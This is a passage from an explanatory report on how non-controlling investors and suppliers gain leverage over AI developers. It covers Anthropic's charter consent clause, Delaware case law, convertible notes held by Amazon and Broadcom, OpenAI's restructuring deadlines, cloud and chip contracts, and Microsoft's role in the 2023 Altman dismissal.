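The best-documented AI case is a clause in an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, which Anthropic added between September 2023 and March 2025. The clause allowed for some board decisions to require the support of either 61% of the serving directors or the one director elected by holders of voting preferred stock. The charter did not list these decisions but referred to "the matters set forth in the Investors' Rights Agreement", which was not public.

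Anthropic's board had five seats at the time. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be able to elect three of the five directors from November 2024. With all five seats filled, the trust's directors would have 60% of the votes, just short of the threshold, so they could win an ordinary vote but could not pass anything on the list by themselves. They needed the support of one of the other two directors. The preferred shareholders' director could not block a decision that the other four supported.

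How much this weakened the trust depends on what was on the list. Such lists commonly include large loans, sales of important technology, and the hiring or dismissal of senior executives. If Anthropic's list included dismissing senior executives, the trust's three directors could not have dismissed the chief executive on their own.

Amazon and Google had no part in choosing the preferred shareholders' director, because their preferred stock carried no votes. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held the seat in October 2026. The clause therefore gave extra weight to a venture investor's choice of director.

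The rule may have been in the charter because of a 2024 court ruling. According to a summary on JD Supra, the industry's model documents were changed after the ruling to specify that any requirement for a particular director's approval must appear in the charter. A company could put the requirement there and still keep the list of decisions that need approval in a private contract, as Anthropic did.

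By September 2026 the clause had gone. The investors' rights agreement was still private in early October, but loops thought it probably continued to give the preferred shareholders' director some powers. Anthropic published that agreement with its IPO filing on October 26. Rijo lists the other contracts in the filing, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial contracts. The list does not mention the voting agreement, although the charter implied that the trust had signed it. Venture voting agreements normally end at an IPO, which may be why Anthropic left it out.

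### Will a court enforce these rights?

The 2024 ruling was *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. When Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014, he held 96.8% of the votes, enough to choose the directors. He also had an agreement that required the board to get his approval for many important decisions. A pension fund that had bought shares in 2014 sued in March 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026).

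The judge, Laster, considered these vetoes together and held them all invalid, because Delaware's statute gives the management of a company to its board. The same terms would probably have been lawful in the charter, where any buyer of the shares could have read them. Laster also distinguished agreements about how to govern a company from ordinary commercial contracts. A lender can forbid a borrower to take on more debt, for example, although that also restricts the board. So even under the ruling, a cloud provider's veto would have been fairly safe in a genuine loan agreement but at risk in a side letter about its shares.

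Laster applied the same reasoning in two more cases that year, *Wagner v. BRP Group* and *Seavitt v. N-Able*, which Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Decisions of Delaware Courts* (2025) groups with *Moelis*. In *Seavitt* he held that a general reference in the charter to a shareholder agreement did not give that agreement's terms the force of the charter. Anthropic's clause was more specific, because the charter itself contained the voting rule and left out only the list. Nobody seems to have tested the clause in court.

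Delaware's legislature responded within months by passing a new section 122(18), which the governor signed on July 17, 2024. It took effect on August 1 and applied retroactively, as Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) explains. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company may now contract with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions or to require their approval before it acts. The board decides what the company must receive in return, which can be as little as the shareholder's promise to do something. The section does not require the shareholder to have a vote, so an investor can hold such a right with only non-voting shares, or before buying any shares.

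A contract still can't contradict the charter. Anthropic could not use a side letter to promise Amazon a director's seat that the charter lets the trust fill. A contract also can't include anything that would be unlawful in a charter. Directors keep their duties to the company, so shareholders may sue over a bad bargain. But if the company breaks a valid agreement, the investor can seek the remedies available under the law governing the contract, which may include a court order to stop the breach.

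The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on January 20, 2026, because the pension fund had sued too late. The court held that the vetoes were "voidable", which meant they stood unless someone challenged them in time. Had they been "void", they would have had no legal effect, however long ago they were agreed. The time limit was three years from when the agreement was signed, according to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. The court did not decide whether the vetoes were valid or address the substance of the new section, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes. Judges are still working out how far the distinction between void and voidable reaches. In June 2026, Laster spent much of an opinion of more than 100 pages on it in *Dollens v. Goosehead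 Insurance*, according to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026).

An investor in an AI developer is now in a fairly secure position, because the statute supports new consent rights and the time limit protects many old ones.

### Should companies govern themselves by private contract?

Legal scholars disagreed about these agreements well before *Moelis*. Gabriel Rauterberg's *The Separation of Voting and Control* (2021) found that about 15% of companies going public had a shareholder agreement, so these contracts are not confined to small private firms. Shareholders used them mainly to bargain over board seats, and the number of votes an investor held was therefore often a poor guide to its power. Supporters also argue that the signatories are well-advised investors who can judge what suits their company better than a legislature can. Olshan's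 *Law360 Reports on Delaware Supreme Court Case to Protect DGCL* mentions a brief from four law professors supporting the company, Moelis, in the appeal.

In *Stealth Governance* (2022), Jill Fisch accepts that companies may tailor their own rules, but objects when they do so in shareholder agreements rather than in the charter and bylaws. Later investors and employees with shares may not know what the company has promised, and courts tend to treat the agreements as ordinary contracts, without the limits that company law places on a charter.

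Fisch's objection seems stronger for AI developers than for most companies. An investor who worries about hidden promises can ask to see them, pay less for the shares or refuse to buy, but the people affected by a powerful AI model can do none of these things. In 2025 anyone could get Anthropic's charter from Delaware for a fee and learn that some decisions needed special approval, but not which ones.

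## Convertible notes: loans that can become ownership

An investor can also lend a developer money through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Until it converts, the holder is a creditor with a claim to repayment, which ordinary shareholders do not have. Amazon made its early investments in Anthropic through convertible notes. The investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round used notes to press for a change in the company's structure.

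### How a note works

Suppose a chipmaker lends $500 million (the principal) to Tarn, the invented AI developer with 100 million shares. The note carries 6% simple interest a year, which Tarn adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. When the loan falls due after three years, on its maturity date, Tarn owes $590 million.

The conversion price determines how many shares the chipmaker can have instead:

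shares = amount converted ÷ conversion price

At a conversion price of $50, the $590 million debt becomes 11.8 million new shares, and Tarn no longer owes the money. Tarn now has 111.8 million shares in total, and the chipmaker owns 10.6% of the company.

If Tarn's shares are worth $100 each by then, the chipmaker will convert, because it would get $1.18 billion of stock, twice the debt. If they are worth only $20 each, it would get $236 million of stock, so it will ask for its $590 million instead. The chipmaker can profit from Tarn's success while keeping a lender's claim if Tarn does badly.

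Lenders usually accept a low interest rate in return for the option to convert. Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible notes in December 2026 at only 0.75% interest, according to *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). The conversion price of about $341 was 30% above Amazon's share price, so buyers gain from converting only if the stock rises by more than that. Start-ups usually give lenders a much better conversion price, often below what the next investors pay.

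The note also specifies what triggers conversion. Some notes convert automatically when the company lists its shares or raises a large round, while others let the holder decide. A conversion cap limits the stake an investor may reach by converting. (In start-up financing, a "cap" on a note more often means a ceiling on the company valuation that sets the conversion price.)

A holder normally can't demand repayment until the note matures or the company defaults, for example by missing a payment, breaking a promise in the contract or becoming insolvent. After a default, the holder can usually demand the whole debt at once, and the interest rate may rise. Rijo reports that the notes Anthropic agreed to issue to the chipmaker Broadcom carry 9% interest, rising to 13% during a breach. Other lenders' contracts often treat a default on one loan as a default on theirs too, so defaulting on even a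 small note can put the company in default on larger debts.

If the note hasn't converted by maturity, Tarn owes the chipmaker cash. If Tarn doesn't have the cash, the two sides will probably renegotiate, and the chipmaker may ask for a lower conversion price or new rights in exchange for more time. The chipmaker could also sue or push Tarn into bankruptcy, where creditors are paid before shareholders, but lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first.

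### The threat of repayment and the option to grow

A threat to demand repayment matters more when the borrower has less cash. If Tarn has $1.5 billion and loses $500 million a month, repaying the chipmaker would leave it with less than two months of cash instead of three. If it has $10 billion, repayment would leave it with just under 19 months of cash instead of 20, and its directors could ignore the threat.

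The chipmaker also has to want the money. It will prefer shares if Tarn is doing well. If Tarn is close to collapse, demanding repayment might bring in little and lose the chipmaker a customer. The threat to demand repayment is strongest in between, when Tarn is weak enough to fear it but could still pay a good part of the debt. Even then, the chipmaker may care less about the cash than about what it can get in exchange for extending the loan, such as a promise to buy only its chips.

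The holder also has leverage because it may take a larger stake later, so other investors have to account for shares that haven't been issued yet. A fund that buys 10 million new Tarn shares would own 9.1% of the company, but only 8.2% once the chipmaker converts its note.

If the new shares carry votes, conversion can change who controls the company. Tarn's founders hold 30 million of its 50 million votes, or 60%. If the chipmaker's 11.8 million shares could vote, the founders' share would fall to 48.5% and they could no longer choose the board by themselves. The chipmaker might convert just before an important vote, or offer not to convert if the founders give it something it wants. If it received non-voting shares instead, the founders would keep their 60%.

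### Amazon's notes

Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a quarterly report by Amazon (2026). It converted some of the notes into non-voting preferred stock in early 2025 and more in early 2026.

*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter article, reports that the remaining notes had $6.2 billion of principal at the time of the listing and could convert into 1.84 billion shares, an average of about $3.37 a share. Technopolis News gives two conversion prices, about $2.09 and $5.05, depending on when Amazon bought the notes. These figures are consistent if about $2.2 billion of the principal converts at the lower price and $4.0 billion at the higher one. The public paid $83 a share, almost 25 times the average conversion price.

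The notes convert into non-voting Class N stock, so Amazon could not use them to outvote the founders. Conversion gives Amazon a larger claim on Anthropic's value and more shares to sell to buyers who could vote them.

Amazon valued its notes at $42.2 billion at the end of March 2026, $97.9 billion at the end of June (according to the investment platform INDmoney) and $146.2 billion at the end of September. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion at the end of September. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) could not fully explain the $15.7 billion difference.

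Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current value, so it reports a loss when its own value rises. These losses came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although no cash left the company. Amazon could not demand the full $130.5 billion debt in cash, because the principal was only $6.2 billion and most of the total is the value of the shares Amazon could receive.

### How 12%, 14.6% and 1.84 billion shares fit together

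Reports of Amazon's stake give figures that seem to conflict. The share counts, at least, are easy to reconcile, because Amazon's total holding is the sum of its shares from preferred stock and the shares it got from notes at the listing.

| Amazon's Class N shares | Millions |
|---|---|
| From preferred stock, at the listing | 1,643.7 |
| From notes, at the listing | 292.8 |
| **Held after the listing** | **1,936.5** |
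| From the remaining notes, if all convert | 1,547.7 |
| **Total after full conversion** | **3,484.1** |

Before the listing, the notes covered 1.84 billion shares. Amazon has received 292.8 million of these, and 1,547.7 million are still to come, so adding 1.84 billion to its current holding would count the 292.8 million twice.

Anthropic had about 13.22 billion shares after the listing, and Amazon owns 1.94 billion of them, or 14.6%. Full conversion would raise Amazon's holding to 3.48 billion shares and the total to about 14.77 billion, so Amazon would own 23.6%.

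The 12% cap is harder to explain. Lichtenberg says Amazon could convert notes only while its stake in Anthropic was at or below 12%. But the shares from Amazon's preferred stock alone would have been about 12.7% of the shares outstanding after the listing. If the cap were based on that count, Amazon could not have converted any notes, yet it converted notes into nearly 293 million shares.

A 12% cap can allow Amazon's 14.6% holding only if it leaves out some of Amazon's shares or uses a larger total. A larger total seems more likely. Amazon's holding would be 12% of about 16.1 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors count 18.1 billion shares when they include every share that Anthropic's staff plans and other commitments could create, or 16.6 billion without Amazon's remaining notes. Amazon owns 11.7% of the smaller figure. The match isn't exact, but a count that includes most of the staff's future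 shares would explain how Amazon's holding fits under the cap.

### Who benefits from the cap

Amazon could waive this ownership cap, although such caps usually protect the company. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "Amazon has elected not to waive" it for the listing. Investors in listed companies often ask for similar caps on themselves, commonly at 4.99% or 9.99%, to stay below the levels at which large shareholders have extra duties under American securities law. They can usually raise or lift the cap by giving notice.

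Amazon may have had several reasons for leaving the cap in place. Until the notes are converted, changes in their value don't affect its reported profit. If Amazon had converted them all, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would have reduced that profit by roughly another $13 billion. A smaller shareholding may also attract less attention from competition authorities, and American merger-filing rules treat notes differently from voting shares.

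The notes also give Amazon some protection that shares don't. They convert at about $3.37, the IPO price or a ten-day average of the share price, whichever is lowest. If Anthropic's shares fell below $3.37, Amazon would receive more of them for the same principal. This protection is worth little now because the stock would have to lose about 96% of its IPO value to reach that price. It would have been worth much more in 2023.

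The remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Room opens when Anthropic issues more shares or Amazon sells some. If Amazon sold 100 million shares, notes could convert into about as many new ones, leaving its holding roughly unchanged. Amazon could therefore sell a lot of stock over several years and remain one of Anthropic's largest owners. It probably can't start selling immediately, because it told investors that it expected a lock-up, a period after a listing when existing holders are not allowed to sell.

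So Amazon has a good deal of control over when its stake grows, even though conversion follows a schedule. It can sell shares to make room under the cap, and it may be able to waive the cap later, as it could have at the listing. If it converted everything and sold all 3.48 billion shares to one buyer, that buyer would have about 14.5% of the general vote, compared with about 9.3% for a buyer of Amazon's current holding. A single buyer is unlikely because the shares would cost about $289 billion at the IPO valuation, but Amazon could sell large blocks to several buyers.

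### Could Amazon demand its money back?

Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity, but that is hardly a threat to the company now. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the full $6.2 billion of principal was less than 5% of that. The share sales in November added more than $100 billion, and Amazon has since converted part of the principal.

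The maturity date is a much greater risk to Amazon than to Anthropic. At the average conversion price, the remaining notes have about $5.2 billion of principal, but the shares they can convert into were worth about $128 billion at the IPO price. If Anthropic repaid only principal and interest, as borrowers normally do, Amazon would lose well over $100 billion. Amazon will surely sell shares or try to waive the cap before that happens. Mowshowitz calls the notes "already de facto converted", which is right about their value, though Amazon still has some choice over the timing.

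A few years ago the same notes could have given Amazon leverage over Anthropic. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $1 billion a year and Amazon had invested more than $5 billion. Anthropic would have found it very hard to repay that without another rich investor. But Amazon could have demanded the money only after a default or at maturity, and there is no public sign that it ever threatened to. The shares were already becoming much more valuable than the debt.

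### OpenAI's notes and the deadline to restructure

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round, which raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, took notes whose conversion into shares depended on OpenAI restructuring. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the business limited how much profit its investors could receive. The new investors wanted ordinary shares without such a limit, which OpenAI could not give them until it restructured.

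OpenAI did not publish the agreement with its announcement, so accounts of its terms came from reporters. The New York Times, which had seen documents from the round, reported that the funding would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. Reuters reported that investors could then take back their money or renegotiate the valuation. The two accounts are compatible, because investors who are owed $6.6 billion can ask for repayment or instead accept a lower conversion price, which would have given them more of the company for the same money.

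The notes made it expensive for OpenAI not to restructure, but they did not let the investors restructure it themselves. The nonprofit's board had to agree, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, could go to court to stop a plan they thought unfair to the nonprofit.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a shorter deadline for OpenAI to restructure in March 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in the company at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank told its shareholders that $10 billion would be paid in April and the other $30 billion around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025, the second payment would shrink to $10 billion, and the total to $20 billion. SoftBank planned for other investors to provide $10 billion of the full amount.

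SoftBank's condition in some ways put more pressure on OpenAI than the notes did. SoftBank could simply withhold its money, while noteholders would have had to recover theirs from a company that might already have spent it. Losing $20 billion would also have hurt OpenAI more than having to repay $6.6 billion, since it was signing computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025.

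OpenAI's restructuring on October 28, 2025 ended both conditions, about eleven months before the noteholders' deadline and two months before SoftBank's. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no limit on investors' profits. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December, which brought its own part of the deal to $30 billion.

### How much did the deadlines change?

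OpenAI's leaders wanted to restructure anyway, because they expected to need far more capital than investors would provide under a profit limit. The conditions probably affected when OpenAI restructured more than whether it did. They also gave more bargaining power to anyone whose agreement OpenAI needed, including Microsoft, since a long negotiation could now cost the company $20 billion.

The investors did not get everything OpenAI first proposed. In December 2024 it announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said SoftBank's investment could still go ahead in full. SoftBank evidently cared more about owning ordinary shares than about who chose the directors.

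By October 2025 the investors would have had little reason to carry out their threats. OpenAI's employees sold shares that month at a $500 billion valuation, more than three times that of the 2024 round. A noteholder that took its money back would have given up most of that gain. SoftBank had the right to invest at a $300 billion valuation, so the $20 billion it could withhold would have bought shares worth roughly $33 billion. The buyers at $500 billion presumably expected the restructuring to go through, so a failure would have lowered these figures. But if OpenAI had missed the deadline by a few weeks, SoftBank would probably have given it more time.

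## Staged funding and cloud contracts: what gives the terms their force

SoftBank and the noteholders could put pressure on OpenAI only through money. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer usually also supplies the developer with computing power and customers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners".

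Suppose Tarn, the invented AI developer, has promised its cloud provider only a monthly meeting about Tarn's plans. Tarn's managers are free to ignore what the provider says there, but they will probably listen, because the provider will soon decide whether to pay Tarn a $2 billion instalment, which customer gets the next batch of chips, and how hard to sell Tarn's model. The right to a meeting is weak on its own, but it lets the provider tell the managers what it wants while they depend on its decisions.

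### Money

A tranche is one instalment of a promised investment, often payable only if the company meets a condition. In spring 2026, Google and Amazon each bought Anthropic stock up front and promised more money in tranches. Google paid about $10 billion and could tie another $30 billion to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Amazon paid about $5 billion.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that as of October, up to $20 billion was still to come from Google and up to $15 billion from Amazon. Google had probably paid the other $10 billion of its $30 billion as part of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

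Anthropic can ask for Google's money until December 2030. It must reach targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months, and some of its computing contracts with other companies must meet certain conditions. Google can defer the money tied to revenue targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but it blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

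The revenue condition looks fairly easy to meet for now. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Even if quarterly revenue stayed at $17 billion, the twelve-month total would keep rising until mid-2027 as smaller quarters dropped out of it. Delaying one model by a few months probably wouldn't cost Anthropic this money unless the targets rise steeply.

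Amazon's money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity under the two companies' contracts reaches agreed levels, which Anthropic also blacked out. The offer expires in May 2029, thirty months after the listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which also says that Amazon's quarterly report describes the levels as milestones for Amazon's own deliveries. If so, Amazon could delay paying by delivering late, although it would also lose rent. In return for the money, Anthropic would give Amazon non-voting shares, or interest-free notes for any amount that would take Amazon above its ownership cap.

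A condition gives an investor leverage only until the investor pays. Google had promised Anthropic $20 billion if it met certain conditions, but the $10 billion of shares Google bought at the listing counted towards that total, so Anthropic got half the money without having to meet them. Similarly, Zinner explains that the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and paid half of this at the listing.

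| Investor | Conditional money left | What Anthropic needs to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Enough revenue over the past year, and certain conditions in other companies' computing contracts |
| Amazon | $15 billion | Agreed levels of computing capacity, in three steps |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Delivery and installation of AMD's chips |

### Computing power

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and, by mid-2033, $44.9 billion with Microsoft. These minimums make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's computing by July 2033, when that contract ends, it would generally have to pay Google the remaining $21.3 billion. Anthropic can end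 any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity.

A minimum spending commitment affects where Anthropic runs its models, which can benefit Google even without voting rights. While Anthropic's spending is below the minimum, moving work to another supplier doesn't reduce its Google bill, so the other supplier's offer has to be good enough to justify paying both suppliers for the same work.

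The supplier also has some influence over when chips arrive. Anthropic could lose far more from getting chips six months late than it would save in rent, especially if a rival received its chips on time. But chips often arrive late for innocent reasons. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. An outsider would find it very hard to tell such a delay from a deliberate one, and Anthropic might find it almost as hard.

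Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that develops rival models, give the supplier a much simpler way to apply pressure. Once all the capacity is running, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as its average monthly bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could therefore withdraw a great deal of computing power without breaching the contracts, and Anthropic would have only three months to replace it in a market where developers reserve chips years ahead.

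Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and offers to lend it part of the rent. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. It can pay up to $42 billion of this, about a third, with notes that could later convert into shares. When a quarter's rent falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note instead of cash. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes, so it can't use them to fund anything else.

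Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At the normal rate of 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. At the 13% rate for notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period", it would grow to about $1.90 billion. Rijo reports that the rate depends on when Anthropic issues the note, so even a short breach could make a quarter's rent more expensive for years.

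A Breach Period presumably begins when Anthropic fails to pay rent or meet another important obligation. The prospectus warns that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of the lease due immediately, while limiting Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. If Anthropic still owed $80 billion in rent and half of it fell due at once, it might have to find $40 billion in cash just when Broadcom stopped lending. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

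These terms could make it extremely expensive for Anthropic to withhold rent, which a customer would normally consider in a dispute over late or faulty equipment. They don't let Broadcom tell Anthropic what to do with the chips. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO, so the terms had probably not been tested by then.

### Customers

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. According to Lichtenberg, sales through these marketplaces grew from 11% of the company's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports a share of 48% for the first half of the year. Together with the revenue figures, this implies that the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter, so Anthropic may be becoming slightly less dependent on the clouds for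 sales.

A marketplace can influence a developer without removing its product, such as by raising fees, recommending the marketplace's own model first, or taking longer to offer the developer's new release. The fees Anthropic pays to such marketplaces rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, though probably more because of higher sales than higher rates.

Cloud providers also learn what Anthropic charges. The prospectus says they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", and warns that they may learn things about Anthropic that help their competing products. If Google knows what a bank pays for Claude, it can better judge how low it must price Gemini. An investor with a board observer might learn less about individual customers than a cloud provider learns from billing them.

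Amazon's old convertible notes show how a commercial relationship can strengthen a financial right. If any notes remain unconverted when they mature, Amazon can recover the principal by set-off, which means deducting it from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If Anthropic refused to repay, Amazon could keep that money without going to court, as an ordinary lender would have to. Amazon is unlikely to want this because the notes are worth much more as shares, but the right would have been valuable if Anthropic had done badly.

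### How an investment comes back as cloud spending

Suppose Tarn's cloud provider buys $10 billion of new non-voting shares. Over the next two years, Tarn spends $8 billion of it on the provider's computers and $2 billion on staff and other suppliers. The provider reports $8 billion of revenue from Tarn, all of which came from its own investment.

The shares cost the provider more than $2 billion, however, because it also has to supply the computing. If the chips, buildings and electricity for Tarn cost $5 billion, the provider has paid out $15 billion and received $8 billion, so the shares have cost it $7 billion in cash. If it could have rented the same computers to someone else for $8 billion, it has also given up $3 billion in profit, which brings the cost of the shares to the full $10 billion it invested. The arrangement is a bargain for the provider mainly when it has computers that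 nobody else wants, which is unusual during a chip shortage.

The flow of money still matters for influence. Tarn may have had little choice about where to spend the money, especially if it signed a cloud contract on the same day it sold the shares. FTC staff found that developers in the partnerships they studied had to spend much of the investment on their partners' services. Tarn's spending also makes the provider's sales look stronger, and investors may be impressed by growth that the provider partly funded.

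Broadcom's notes shorten the loop by leaving out the cash. Anthropic gets the chips, and Broadcom gets a debt that can turn into shares.

Google's and Amazon's investments can cover only a minority of what Anthropic has committed to spend with them. Google has invested about $33 billion and may add another $10 billion, which together equal 35% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to it. Amazon has invested $18 billion and could invest another $15 billion, which together equal 30% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to it. Anthropic has already spent some of this money, so the true proportions are probably lower. Most of the payments will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

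### What limits the leverage

Zinner points out that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier that tried might do itself a lot of harm.

Suppose Google refused to deliver chips it had promised unless Anthropic delayed a model that competes with Gemini. Anthropic could treat the refusal as a serious breach and, if Google still refused, end the contract. Google would then risk losing at least $121.3 billion of orders, less whatever Anthropic had already spent. Binding contracts therefore protect Anthropic as well as its suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, while most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. A supplier has more freedom to make such demands when the developer wants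 extra chips, earlier delivery or a new contract.

Suppliers also depend on the developers they finance. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of all signed contracts for AI computing power. Anthropic's minimum commitment alone is about 19% of the cloud orders that Amazon has yet to deliver. Broadcom expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announces a deal in which a new company will borrow money to buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to support the equipment's value up to the size of the senior debt, so it could lose billions if its chips are worth much less than expected.

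Anthropic can make suppliers compete for its new contracts. It buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and AMD, and has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a smaller cloud company, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Having this many suppliers gives it less leverage than it might appear, because Google and Broadcom work together on the same chips, and a supplier with no spare computing capacity can't replace another at short notice.

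Money is now the weakest of the three sources of leverage over Anthropic. In the first half of 2025, its computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue, so an investor that withheld a payment could have done serious damage. When it filed for its IPO, it still held most of the $141 billion it had raised, and its operations had brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. With the proceeds of the November share sales, its reserves are about nine times the $27.5 billion in conditional funding still to come from Google, Amazon and AMD. Anthropic could do without that funding for several years, but it could not quickly replace Google's chips or the customers who buy Claude through Amazon.

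## When investors without control tried to change a developer's course

To judge whether an investor changed what an AI developer did, one needs to know what the investor wanted, which right or resource it used, what the developer then did, and what it would probably have done anyway. The last is usually the hardest to find out.

Much of the evidence on Microsoft and OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought in 2024. Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission, and Microsoft of helping them. A federal jury later found for Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, cautions that Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his claims.

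A small episode from those documents shows why the last part of the test matters. In January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked if Nadella had a preference. Nadella said that sooner was best, and the paid version went on sale on February 1. Microsoft got what it wanted, but OpenAI was going to start charging anyway.

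Microsoft may have changed more in 2022. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had told her the company needed to reach $100 million of revenue to keep Microsoft's investment coming. As much as $10 billion was at stake. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its corporate business. It would surely have tried to sell more eventually, but Microsoft's money was a good reason to do so sooner. However, Murati was repeating what Altman said Microsoft wanted, and a chief executive may cite an investor's demands because he wants staff to sell more.

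### The week OpenAI dismissed Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. By Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

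Microsoft mainly wanted to keep OpenAI's staff away from its competitors. Nadella testified that he had tried to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so they would not start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary to employ them, and on Sunday night Nadella announced the offer. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the OpenAI stakes that employees would lose.

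The staff revolt began with some resignations on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, but the offer made it much more dangerous to the board. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and noted that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Without that promise, they would have had to give up valuable stakes in OpenAI and wait for Altman to find money and computers for a new company.

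Microsoft also supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing at the time. Semafor reported that weekend that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as computing rather than cash. Cutting OpenAI off would have been devastating, but none of the messages that GeekWire describes contains such a threat. In public, Nadella said that Microsoft remained "committed to our partnership" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). The directors must have known that OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing, but nobody has shown that this swayed them.

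The other investors had less leverage. Their interests in OpenAI's business gave them no say over the nonprofit's directors. Some considered suing the board, according to Reuters. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, which gave employees a financial reason to want him back.

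The staff probably decided the outcome, because a board can survive angry investors but an AI developer with no researchers is worth very little. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible within three days. Without the offer, Altman might still have returned, but the board would have had more time to find another solution.

### Who joined the new board

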